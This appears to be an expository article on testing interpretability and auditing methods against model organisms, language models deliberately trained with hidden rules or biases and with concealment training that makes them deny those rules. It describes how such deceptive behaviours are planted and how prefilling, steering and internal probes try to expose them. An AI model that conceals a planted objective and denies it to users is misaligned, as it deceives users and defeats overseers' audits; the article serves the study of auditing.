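# Validating query-only interpretability methods against known model internals

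## Query-only methods, internal access and what counts as a known answer

A query-only method, mostly called "black-box" in the literature, investigates a language model using only its input and output text. Examples include asking a chatbot whether it favours a political party, or asking it a thousand political questions and counting which way the answers lean. Internal access ("white-box") means being able to read or change the model's internals. These include the weights, which are the numbers fixed by training; the activations, which are the numbers the model computes at each layer while processing a text; and the gradients, which measure how strongly a small change at some point in the network would affect the output.

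Outsiders can usually study a model only by querying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party assessment of AI developers, describes their access as often limited to a black-box API (a programming interface for sending text and receiving replies) and dependent on the developer's discretion. The accuracy of query-only methods therefore matters, but it is hard to measure. If a method reports that an ordinary model has a concealed preference for one company, nobody can look up whether the report is right. Researchers therefore test the methods on models for which they already have the answer. Such an answer, known independently of the method under test, is called ground truth.

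### What each level of access allows

In a hypothetical example, a developer has trained a travel assistant to recommend one hotel chain, Alder, and to say it has no favourites when asked. An outside investigator has heard only that something may be wrong with the assistant.

With plain chat access, she can write instructions and exchange messages with the model. She might ask for a hotel in each of fifty cities and count how many of the answers are Alders. She might also ask why it chose the Alder in Leeds. The reply ("it is close to the station") is a self-explanation, the model's own account of why it gave an answer or what it is computing. Elicitation is the general term for getting a model to show or state what it does not by default, for example by rewording the question about favourites until the answer includes the name Alder.

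She can do more if she controls the text format. A chat model processes one long text, in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A chat window inserts those markers for her. If she can write the whole text herself, she can use prefilling, where she supplies the first words of the reply, such as "The chain I was trained to promote is", and lets the model continue. She can also use user-turn sampling, where the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The simulated traveller might then complain that every suggestion is an Alder. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) reason that this can work because secrecy training may apply mainly to the assistant's role and have less effect when the model writes as the user. A cruder variant omits the markers and has the model continue raw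 text.

The next level of access is to output probabilities, which a model assigns to every possible next word before producing one. Suppose the assistant names the Crown in Leeds but gave Alder a 30% probability, while a comparable assistant gives it 1%. A single request then reveals a difference that might otherwise take dozens to find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the benefits of access beyond plain querying, since evaluators can estimate the spread of a model's answers directly instead of sampling repeatedly.

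Most interpretability tools need activations, and several only read them without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations. Given a few hundred conversations that ended in an Alder recommendation and a few hundred that did not, it might learn to predict the recommendation before the assistant starts its reply. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. It might show "Alder" there even though the finished reply is "I have no favourites". Cywiński and colleagues show something similar in a model they trained to use the user's gender and deny knowing it. During the denial, there were strong signals for "female" in the middle of the network. They say they picked the examples for clarity.

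A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. If a feature that responds to advertising copy were active on a plain question about Leeds, that would be a clue. The investigator may have a great many features to check, so Cywiński and colleagues rank them by multiplying a feature's average activation on the prompt by log(1/*d*), where *d* is how often the feature is active in general. A feature that is active on every text scores zero, because log 1 is zero. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, could in principle make this search unnecessary. The investigator can ask it in English what the travel assistant is about to promote.

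Other tools change the activations. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. For example, an investigator could copy activations from a question about museums into a question about hotels. If the answer no longer mentions Alder, the recommendation depended on something in the replaced activations. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) obtain one such direction from the difference between activations on honest and dishonest replies, then add it at every position in the text. An investigator could try this on the travel assistant in the hope that it would answer more frankly about its favourites.

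Gradients allow gradient attribution, which scores each part of an input by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. In "cheap hotel in Leeds for my parents", the score might be highest at "hotel" and near zero at "cheap", which would suggest that the topic triggers the recommendation rather than the price. Fine-tuning is further training on examples the investigator chooses. She could train the assistant on a few dozen dialogues in which other assistants list their instructions, then repeat her question. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it counts as internal access even if she uploads the examples through an API and never sees the weights.

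### Where "black-box" ends

Papers differ on what counts as black-box, white-box or grey-box access, the category between the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classes all fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box and fine-tuning with one's own loss function (the formula that training minimises) as white-box. They class access to a model's written-out reasoning as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* classes it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also count querying half-trained versions of a model, or a version without harmlessness training, as black-box, although ordinary customers cannot do this.

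Cywiński and colleagues call a technique black-box if it only feeds in tokens (words or pieces of words) and samples the next ones. They include prefilling and "non-standard affordances" such as user-turn sampling, which has the model continue a half-written user turn. Sheshadri and colleagues also class both techniques as black-box. The classification is sound because neither technique reads or changes the model's activations. But an account with the provider is often not enough to repeat the experiment, though a reader may take "black-box" to mean that it is. Anthropic's API documentation states that Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefilled reply with an error and require the conversation to end with a user message. User-turn sampling is also impossible through an interface that always returns the assistant's turn. DeepSeek and Mistral do accept prefilled replies, according to *Pre-fix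 Assistant Messages*, a guide to LiteLLM, a library that connects to many providers.

Public access has narrowed in other ways too. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* posted an error message stating that OpenAI's GPT-5 series reasoning models do not return output probabilities. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, no API account using Claude Fable 5.2 can edit the earlier conversation around a block of the model's reasoning. The policy is meant to stop distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its outputs. A success rate for prefilling therefore applies only to investigators who have the weights, an arrangement with the developer, or an interface that allows prefilling.

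### The argument over whether queries suffice

As of 2024, voluntary outside audits of leading models had relied almost entirely on queries, as far as was publicly known. Casper and colleagues argued that this was not enough. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which to try and miss behaviours with rare triggers. Models' explanations of their decisions also tend not to match their actual reasoning. Finally, a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but proving that none exists requires further assumptions.

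Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Using queries, she can only collect examples in which it does not. If no classifier could identify the kind of user from the model's internal representations, she would have stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. That inference could still be wrong, because a classifier can fail simply by being the wrong kind. Casper and colleagues themselves call such methods imperfect. Their paper is a survey that makes an argument, and much of its evidence comes from research on attacks, some of it on image models. It does not compare query-only and internal methods on the same models with known answers.

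*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries are the minimum any informative audit needs. Queries are easy to repeat, they work on any architecture, and their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The last claim holds only if the model behaves the same way in the audit as in use. Even so, queries have a real advantage over probes, because they measure behaviour itself rather than something correlated with it. Such arguments are hard to settle without a test.

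### Three ways to know the answer

An early test bed, *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), used more than 2,000 small programs in place of language models. Automated investigators could run the programs on inputs they chose but could not see the code. One program returned a country's capital, but returned "undefined" for countries in South America. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the programs adequately. It tended to find the overall pattern but miss exceptions that applied to only a small part of the inputs.

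GPT-4 is long out of date, so the 48% is now less relevant than two other results from the benchmark. On functions that responded to words about a hidden theme, the agent's success rose from 56% to 89% when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it a few examples to start from. Without them, it tried words like "apple" and "dog" and never came near a narrow theme. On text-editing functions, it scored 23% when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly, and 82% when a judge only had to use its description to pick the right example out of three, where guessing would score 33%. So even when the correct answer is fully known, the choice of scoring rule can more than triple the result.

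The answer key in FIND was complete because someone had written the functions. Researchers have no written version of the function that a language model computes, so they have to get known answers in other ways.

Training is one source of known answers. Experimenters build a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a particular behaviour so that they can test methods on it. The Alder assistant would be one. The planted behaviour is the rule, secret or objective they trained into it. They often add concealment training, which makes the model deny or avoid stating the planted behaviour. Such training would produce Alder's "I have no favourites". An auditor, a person or an AI agent, then has to identify the planted behaviour. Cywiński and colleagues take this set-up from a 2025 game about one model's hidden objective. A careful study also includes decoy models, harmless models used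 to measure false alarms, such as a travel assistant trained only on ordinary questions from tourists.

Experimenters know what they put into a model organism's training data and can check that the model shows the intended behaviour, but they do not know whether it learned exactly the rule they had in mind. If every Alder in the training data was also the most expensive hotel in town, the model may have learned to recommend expensive hotels, and an auditor who correctly reports that rule will be marked wrong. Deliberately training in a behaviour can also leave traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Cywiński and colleagues were concerned that training on only a few hundred examples about a secret would bias the activations and make internal methods look unrealistically good, so they mixed in ten times as many unrelated chats.

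Researchers can test what caused a model's answer by changing one factor and running the model again. For example, a model might recommend the Alder hotel and mention only the nearby station when explaining why. The experimenter then deletes only the line "my boss always stays at Alder" from the prompt. If the model now recommends the Crown, its explanation left out a cause. Activation patching applies the same method inside the network, by replacing some of the model's activations with those from another run. Neither method needs a specially trained model, which is a large advantage, but each result shows only that one factor changed one answer to one prompt. Null results are hard to interpret because two lines in the prompt may each be enough to produce the recommendation, in which case deleting either one changes nothing. Patching can also create a combination of activations that never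 occurs when the model runs normally, and the new output may reflect that disruption rather than the factor being tested.

An experimenter can also set an internal state and then ask the model about it. For example, she might add a direction associated with the sea to the activations and ask whether anything seems unusual. She knows what she added, at which layer, how strongly and in which runs, and no other kind of ground truth gives timing so exactly. She is less certain what the addition represents in the model, because "the sea" is her label for a list of numbers, based on the texts from which she computed it. The model may also answer correctly without reading its internal state, because the addition makes it write about waves and the rest of the reply builds on those words.

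### Counting false alarms as well as hits

Suppose we test a method on 10 models with a planted rule and 10 clean models. It identifies the planted rule in 8 of the first group and reports a rule in 3 of the clean models. Its recall, the share of planted rules it identifies, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of clean models in which it reports a rule, is 30%. Its specificity, the share of clean models in which it reports no rule, is 70%. Specificity and the false-alarm rate always add up to 100%.

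High recall is easy to achieve on its own, because a method that generates enough guesses about every model will include the right one fairly often. The agent in AuditBench makes ten predictions per investigation and succeeds if any of them matches. That is a reasonable way to compare tools when every tool gets ten guesses. But all 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures recall and there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with. Chance also affects the success rate. If an auditor only has to say whether a model treats its user as male or female, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

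On the twenty test models, 8 of the invented method's 11 alarms are right. If it performed at the same rates on 1,000 models, of which 10 have a hidden rule, it would identify 8 of the 10 and raise 297 false alarms among the other 990. Its recall would still be 80%, but fewer than 3 in 100 of its alarms would be right. Ten clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. At 95% confidence, 3 false alarms out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 0 out of 10 is compatible with a rate as high as 31%.

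## Planting a behaviour and proving that the model has it

A model organism works as a test only if the model has the behaviour in the answer key. Training often fails to produce this behaviour as intended. The model may not follow the rule, or may follow it where it should not, and a crude training recipe can damage the model so badly that it can no longer hold the conversation an auditor needs. The experimenter therefore has to measure the model's behaviour after training.

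### From a rule to training data

She first chooses a trigger, which is the context that should bring out the behaviour, and a reaction, which is what the model should do in that context. For the Alder assistant, the trigger might be a business trip and the reaction an Alder recommendation. A trigger can also be an arbitrary string, as in password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless behaviours. Some of their models bring up submarines when the topic is military, some favour Italian dishes when the topic is food, and some repeat eight false facts about baking cakes, including that the oven should be at 450°F.

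The most direct way to train in such a rule is to write conversations in which the assistant already follows it, then fine-tune the model to reproduce the assistant's replies. A less direct way is to have a language model write synthetic documents, such as news articles, advertisements or CVs, that describe the behaviour or take it for granted, then train the target model on them as ordinary text. For Alder, one such document might be a trade-magazine article about a travel assistant that sends business customers to Alders.

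Each preference pair contains two replies to the same prompt, one naming the Alder and one naming the Crown. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. If the replies differ only in which hotel they name, the model can learn little from the pair except to prefer the Alder.

Experimenters usually plant a behaviour in a finished chat model. Szablewski and colleagues also tried a method closer to how a developer might introduce one by accident. They reran the original preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, after changing a few of the preference pairs. To plant the preference for Italian food, they changed about 1.2% of roughly 378,000 pairs. By comparison, they trained one of their finished-model versions on only 224 documents, all written to carry the preference.

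They also made 96 models by distillation. A "teacher" that already had the behaviour answered prompts, and a "student" trained on the answers. Teacher and student always came from different model families, because a student built on the same base model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

Finally, the experimenter can mix in unrelated data so that the new examples don't all share the new behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of unrelated data and data showing the behaviour.

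### Training the model to deny it

A model trained only to act on a rule may describe the rule when an auditor asks. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) observed this in models trained to hint at a secret word in a guessing game, as reported in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Auditing agents that could only chat with these models scored very well because the models talked openly about the game.

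Concealment training is meant to prevent that. For Alder, the experimenter would add dialogues in which a customer asks whether the assistant favours any chain and the assistant says no. She would keep the business-trip examples in the mix, since training on denials alone might weaken the behaviour. Afterwards she has to measure the behaviour again and should also ask about facts the model was not trained to hide. If the model has learned to deny everything, even that it speaks English, an auditor could tell that it was trained to conceal something without learning anything about hotels.

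Some of AuditBench's variants of each behaviour include adversarial training, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that the benchmark does not hold the strength of the behaviour constant across variants. If a variant with adversarial training is harder to audit, this may be because it shows the behaviour less often. The seven recipes in *The Model Organism Lottery* have no concealment step, and the resulting models are hard to detect only because the behaviour rarely appears outside its topic.

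### The behaviour rate with and without the trigger

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) defines the behaviour rate *r* as the share of trigger inputs on which the model shows the reaction, and *r_c* as the same share on matched inputs with the trigger removed. A good model organism has a high *r* and a low *r_c*.

Suppose the experimenter writes 50 hotel requests that mention a business trip, and 50 copies in which the trip is a holiday. Before training, the assistant names an Alder for 15 of the business requests and 11 of the holiday requests, so *r* = 0.30 and *r_c* = 0.22. After training, the counts are 37 and 10, so *r* = 0.74 and *r_c* = 0.20. Mentioning a business trip raises the rate by 8 percentage points before training and by 54 after.

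Suppose a second training run gives counts of 37 and 35. Its *r* is also 0.74, but its *r_c* is 0.70. This model has learned to recommend Alders to most users in both groups, so the answer key is wrong about it. Fifty prompts also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for 37 out of 50 runs from about 0.60 to 0.84.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem with real models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to give biased answers to multiple-choice medical questions. In one group the model picks rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, in another it picks aggressive treatment when the patient is young, and in the third it picks a low dose when the patient is Asian. For the age and race biases they required *r* of at least 0.60 and *r_c* of at most 0.30. For the gender bias the limits were 0.75 and 0.05, because the model almost never chose the biased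 answer before this training.

Twelve training settings with preference pairs for the age bias gave an average *r* of 0.63 and an average *r_c* of 0.34. These averages met the limit for *r* but not for *r_c*, and only two of the twelve settings met both. The gender bias was much easier to plant: six settings gave an average *r* of 0.86 and an average *r_c* of 0.02, and all six met both limits. Over all recipes and biases, 163 of 603 saved models met both limits.

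A low *r_c* on its own is weak evidence that a model has the planted behaviour. When Wang and colleagues left out a term that rewards the preferred answer directly, the age-bias models averaged an *r_c* of 0.15, well within the limit, but an *r* of only 0.17. Many of these models avoided the biased option only because they had stopped answering, and 43% of the replies contained no usable answer.

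Szablewski and colleagues used a different control, a set of 1,000 general prompts screened to remove the trigger topic. Among the directly trained models in the main results, the reaction appeared in 0.14% of replies on average and in at most 1% for any one model. Among the distilled students, the average was 0.24% and the highest rate was 3.2%. This control would catch a model that mentions submarines in a recipe, but it is less likely than matched inputs to catch one that mentions them when asked about cargo shipping, because a general set contains few prompts so close to the trigger topic.

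Both rates should also be compared with the original model's. Before this training, OLMo already mentioned submarines in 21% of its replies on military topics, and the trained versions did so in roughly 75% to 80%. The Italian-food versions showed their preference in only 9% to 15% of replies about food, up from 3% before training. An auditor who asked a typical Italian-food version fifty food questions would see about six replies that favoured Italian food, compared with one or two from the original. She could easily miss the preference if she asked too few questions, even on the right topic.

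### General ability and natural text

A model can have a perfect *r* and *r_c* and still be a poor test. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier works on model organisms and found that all reported the behaviour rate, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold a general conversation. They also cite *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, which found that many released model organisms follow instructions less well than the models they came from. The note calls for more natural model organisms.

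This damage matters a great deal for query-only methods because they depend on the model's ability to answer. Wang and colleagues measure the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which a language model grades replies to open questions. They divide each score by the original model's score, so 1 means no loss.

The test for natural text has the trained model and the original solve the same school mathematics problems and write out their reasoning. A judge model is given labelled examples from both, then guesses which one wrote each new solution. If the judge is right a fraction *d* of the time, the naturalness score is 2(1 − *d*), capped at 1. The score is therefore 1 if the judge does no better than chance (*d* = 0.5), and 0.45 if it is right 77.5% of the time.

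They applied these checks to 80 released models from Pando, a benchmark in which each model follows a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. These models had been trained only on "yes" or "no" answers. Their MT-Bench scores averaged 86% of the original model's, and their text naturalness averaged only 47%. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. An auditor's failure with such a model shows that the training damaged the model, and is little evidence about whether asking for explanations works.

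Wang and colleagues then retrained all 80 models on preference pairs with the same rules, requiring at least 95% accuracy on each rule. Knowledge, conversation and text naturalness all recovered significantly. They reran nine methods of recovering the rule to see whether models that had regained more ability also became easier to interpret. They did with the logit lens, where changes in the four quality scores explained an extra 25% of the variation in how much the method's success changed. For prefilling, a query-only method, those changes explained 2%, no more than chance would produce. Retraining therefore did not clearly help prefilling, the only method that asked the models for a reason, although it collected only ten tokens of explanation per question.

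Among the original 80 models, those with better general ability had rules that were easier to recover, but this correlation disappeared once Wang and colleagues controlled for how complicated each rule was. Without that control, the correlation was just as strong for an agent that saw only ten question-and-answer pairs and had no access to the model, so the model's ability could not have been helping the agent. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training on them does less damage to the model's general ability. The comparison before and after retraining avoids this problem because each rule stays the same.

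### Why narrow training flatters internal methods

Fine-tuning on one narrow topic can also leave marks in a model's activations, even on texts that have nothing to do with the topic. Minder and colleagues showed this by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 samples of general text. At each of the first five token positions they subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result:

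*δ_j* = average of (*h_j*, fine-tuned − *h_j*, original)

Here *h_j* is the list of activations at position *j*. If fine-tuning had changed only what the model does with cakes, *δ_j* should reveal little about cakes, because few of the samples are about baking. Patchscope is a method that inserts activations into a prompt and records which words the model then predicts. When it was applied to *δ_j* for a model trained on false baking facts, the top words included "culinary". Steering the fine-tuned model with *δ_j* made it respond to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cake baking.

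An auditing agent built on GPT-5 received these readings and was tested on 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the readings and five test prompts, the agent identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. With the readings and no prompts, it did so for 82%. An agent with fifty prompts and no readings did so for 39%.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training error by favouring baking all the time, so it doesn't need to learn when baking is relevant. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran both models in parallel and replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along *δ_j* with the original model's. In all three cases, the fine-tuned model got worse at predicting its own training data. On ordinary text, two of the three models got better, as expected if the constant bias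 had been hurting their predictions. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse, but replacing components along unrelated directions harmed it about as much.

We therefore can't infer much about ordinary models from the gap between 91% and 39%. Narrow training had created a signal that only the internal method could use. Minder and colleagues found little or no such signal after broad chat training, which is closer to how developers make the models that people use. The internal method also needs the original model for comparison. An outside auditor may not have it, and if a behaviour developed during the main training, there is no clean earlier version.

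The traces do not always appear. Wang and colleagues used the method to check for them by counting the share of recovered words that relate to the planted behaviour. In their medical models, that share was about 1% or less for every recipe without mixed-in data. Among Szablewski and colleagues' models, the two trained on documents about cake baking stood out, at 23% and 25%, while most of the others were near zero. An experimenter therefore has to measure the traces in each model rather than infer them from narrow training.

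### The same behaviour rate, but very different readability

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training recipe alone determines whether an internal method succeeds. They trained 61 models from two small base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, using seven recipes. One recipe changed the data in the original preference training. The other six added preference pairs, demonstrations or documents afterwards, each with and without unrelated data.

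A model that shows its behaviour more often may be easier to interpret for that reason alone. The amount of training data and the learning rate (the size of each training step) were therefore adjusted until the models trained to have the same behaviour showed it about equally often. On new prompts, almost all were within 6 percentage points of the version trained on changed original data. The cake-baking OLMo models trained on documents fell short of that version by slightly more.

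Szablewski and colleagues also excluded models whose planted behaviour an investigator could identify from ordinary outputs alone. A language model that did not know the behaviour read each model's ordinary replies to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed what was odd about the model that wrote them. Its guesses were close to worthless for nearly every model, but they revealed the behaviour of the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. The team excluded those models, the students distilled from them and, for consistency, the matching Gemma models. One of their internal methods has an investigator read text from a steered model, so if the model already mentions submarines without steering, the method would be wrongly credited with revealing the behaviour.

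This exclusion makes sense for comparing internal methods with one another. But results on the suite can't show that internal methods beat queries, because its builders kept only the models on which a very simple query-only reading failed. In that reading, the investigator saw answers about jokes, hobbies and rainy weekends and could not ask a question. An auditor who asked about naval battles would have seen submarines in about three replies out of four.

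The internal methods gave very different results even when behaviour rates were matched. The table covers the five OLMo submarine models. Its last two columns give the total probability that the logit lens put on behaviour-related words when Szablewski and colleagues applied it to the activation difference between each model and its original.

| Recipe | Submarines in replies on military topics | Logit lens, second-to-last layer | Logit lens, last layer |
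|---|---|---|---|
| Changed original preference data | 80.5% | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs only | 74.9% | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations only | 75.2% | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the model trained only on demonstrations has a reading twenty times as high as the model with changed original data, although the latter mentions submarines slightly more often. One layer earlier, the demonstration model has the weakest reading of the five. A researcher who built only one of these models and looked at one layer could have reached very different conclusions about the logit lens, depending on which model and layer they chose. Without the original model to subtract, the 68.7% falls to about 0.001%.

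Activation oracles and steering also gave widely varying results. Changing the original preference data gave the lowest or second-lowest score with both methods in nearly every case, but the ranking of the other recipes varied by behaviour and between OLMo and Gemma. New training data for the same submarine behaviour also changed the scores. Reordering the training examples had much less effect, though Szablewski and colleagues tested that only on the cake-baking models, which were hard to read anyway.

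The behaviour was even harder to identify in the distilled students. Activation oracles led to the right behaviour in 41.1% of judgements on the directly trained models, 16.3% on students of trained teachers, and 5.6% on students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns from its teacher's ordinary replies and so avoids the odd style of the original training data. Distillation also takes little compute, since it does not require rerunning a whole training stage.

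These models are very small and have harmless behaviours, and larger ones could respond differently. But the result already undermines any success rate based on a single recipe.

### When the model mentions the bias in its reasoning

Wang and colleagues' medical models let researchers compare queries with internal tools on the same models. An auditing agent built on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, received ten of a medical model's answers and could then send that model further questions, within a limit of 15 turns. In some runs, the agent could also request a reading of the model's internals. A judge scored the agent's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

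The medical models were trained to output only an answer letter, so no training targeted the reasoning they also wrote out at test time. When they chose the biased option, models with the race bias cited the patient's race in 79% of their reasoning texts. Models with the gender bias cited gender in 44%, and models with the age bias cited age in 9%. Query-only audits also worked best on race and worst on age. Across all 163 models, how often a model mentioned its bias correlated at 0.79 with how well the query-only audit went.

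Much of that correlation may come from the large differences between the three biases, so it does not show that talkativeness matters as much among models with the same bias. It is still plausible that talkativeness makes a bias easier to find. If a model writes that Asian patients may need less of a drug, the auditor only has to read it. The age-bias models rarely mentioned age, so the auditor had to think of varying it.

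Internal tools did not reliably help when the models did not disclose the behaviour. SAE features, the Jacobian lens and steering towards honesty all improved the score on the race models. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. In one audit it surfaced "Asians", "ethnicity" and "minimal", and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44. The readings helped most where the model's text already revealed the bias.

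On the age models, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In one audit, a steered reply contained a made-up lithium prescription. The agent then suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, used one run's whole budget on that link, and never tested the patient's age. The agent's score fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

Every audited model had a bias, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. In the query-only condition, the agent used on average 3.4 of its 15 turns, so the scores for age in particular may reflect the agent stopping early as much as what queries can reveal.

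### What mixing and merging repair

Minder and colleagues found that unrelated data removed much of the trace in their models. Adding even a tenth as much ordinary web text to 40,000 training documents about false facts weakened the readings considerably. With equal amounts, their auditing agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general topic. However, adding web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. In a small Llama model, the traces fell to the background level at the first step, but the model also lost part of the behaviour that the training was supposed to plant.

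Szablewski and colleagues got much less consistent results when they held the behaviour rate constant. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing made two models substantially harder to read, made two substantially easier, and left four about the same. Some of the effect Minder and colleagues saw may therefore come from a weaker behaviour, though the two experiments also differ in their data and number of training examples.

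Mixing in chat data also makes the reasoning text less natural. Wang and colleagues compared models with and without it in six pairings of bias and recipe, and naturalness fell in all six, by 0.03 to 0.16 on their scale from 0 to 1. The models had picked up the style of the added conversations. With one chat collection, 11% of their reasoning texts contained bulleted lists, against 1.5% for the original model. A judge or an auditor can notice this change in style without learning anything about the bias.

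Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour, while Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason. These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because Minder and colleagues were using plain web text to reduce strong traces, while Wang and colleagues' models had almost no traces to reduce. It makes sense to measure the traces first, mix in other data only if they are present, and then check the behaviour and the writing style again.

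Merging works on the finished weights. The experimenter takes a weighted average of the trained model and its original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) × *W*(original) + *q* × *W*(trained)

Setting *q* = 1 gives the trained model, and *q* = 0 gives the original. When Wang and colleagues lowered *q* from 1 to 0.8 in one age-bias model, the behaviour rate *r* stayed at about 0.72 to 0.76 and *r_c* did not change, while medical accuracy and text naturalness moved back towards the original model's levels. At *q* = 0.6 and below, *r* fell under the required 0.60. The experimenter therefore has to find a value of *q* that reduces the damage without weakening the behaviour.

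Merged models had the best average quality scores for all three biases, but their advantage over unmerged models trained on preference pairs was only 0.003 to 0.012 on the same scale. Many merged models also lost too much of the behaviour. Only 58 of 315 merged candidates (18%) met the limits for *r* and *r_c*, compared with 47% of unmerged candidates. The medical models had hardly any activation traces to begin with, so it is still unknown whether merging would remove strong traces like those in the cake-baking models.

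## Giving the query-only method a fair baseline

Once a model has the behaviour in the answer key, researchers can use it to compare an internal tool with a query-only method. The comparison will mislead them if the auditor without the tool asks poor questions. Suppose ten travel assistants are each trained to favour a different hotel chain. An auditor who reads ten recommendations from each assistant names the right chain for five of them. An auditor who also has SAE features names the right chain for eight, so internal access seems to have revealed three more. But if asking each assistant "why this hotel?" would also have revealed eight chains, the SAE features did no better than an obvious question.

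In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder, where an internal tool appears to add information that better questioning would have obtained. They argue that earlier test beds can't rule it out, because those test beds don't control what the models will explain or how many queries an auditor may send. Unequal budgets can also bias the result in favor of the query-only method. In a personal recap of *Pando*, one of its developers objects that AuditBench gave Petri, an automated query-only auditor, a high budget, while the SAE auditor received results on only a fixed set of 50 prompts.

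### The same ten answers for every auditor

Each of Pando's 720 models makes a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields. The car-buying models receive a brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition, each with two possible values, and five numbers such as price and horsepower. Other models pick films or judge whether a request violates a safety policy. The planted behaviour is a decision tree, a rule that checks one field at a time. It might first check whether the car is used, then whether it costs less than $40,000. Each tree uses one to four fields, and the others don't affect the decision.

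Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples per rule and kept only the models that scored above 95% on new inputs. A third of the models learned to answer only "yes" or "no". Another third also learned to give the true reason ("yes, because the car is used"). The rest learned to give the correct decision with a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one. The experimenters therefore know in advance whether a model's explanation will help an auditor or mislead it.

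The auditor is a pair of language models. GPT-5.1 receives ten randomly chosen inputs with the audited model's answers and proposes a rule that the model might follow. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the other 90 inputs. Half of the 100 inputs have the answer "yes", so guessing scores about 50%.

Every version of the auditor sees the same ten answers and receives at most one extra piece of information. The query-only version receives an explanation, obtained by prefilling "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model write ten more tokens. The other versions receive the output of one internal tool, run on the same ten inputs.

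Gradient attribution here scores each field by how strongly its tokens affect the choice between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching (RelP) does the same with a modified gradient calculation. Circuit tracing builds a graph of the internal features that lead from the input to the answer.

### What the extra information was worth

The table gives percent accuracy on the 90 unseen inputs. Each figure is an average over about 240 models, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly ±2 points. The last row is for a program that Zhong and colleagues included for calibration, which uses no language model and has no access to internals.

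| Information added to the ten answers | Models that explain truthfully | Models trained without explanations | Models that explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Elicited explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradient attribution | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
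| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a search over decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

The truthful models show why the elicitation confounder matters when relevance patching is compared only with the bare answers. Relevance patching gains 6.4 points over those answers, its largest gain in the table, but asking the model for its reason gains 8.8.

False explanations lowered accuracy to 73.1%, against 75.0% for the answers alone. That difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but the auditor's written rules confirm that the explanations misled it, since they named fields from the false tree 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. Gradient attribution still raised accuracy by 2.6 points on these models, and relevance patching by 3.7. On the models trained without explanations, the gains were 2.9 and 4.7 points. The logit lens,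 SAE features and circuit tracing never beat the answers alone by more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes did noticeably worse.

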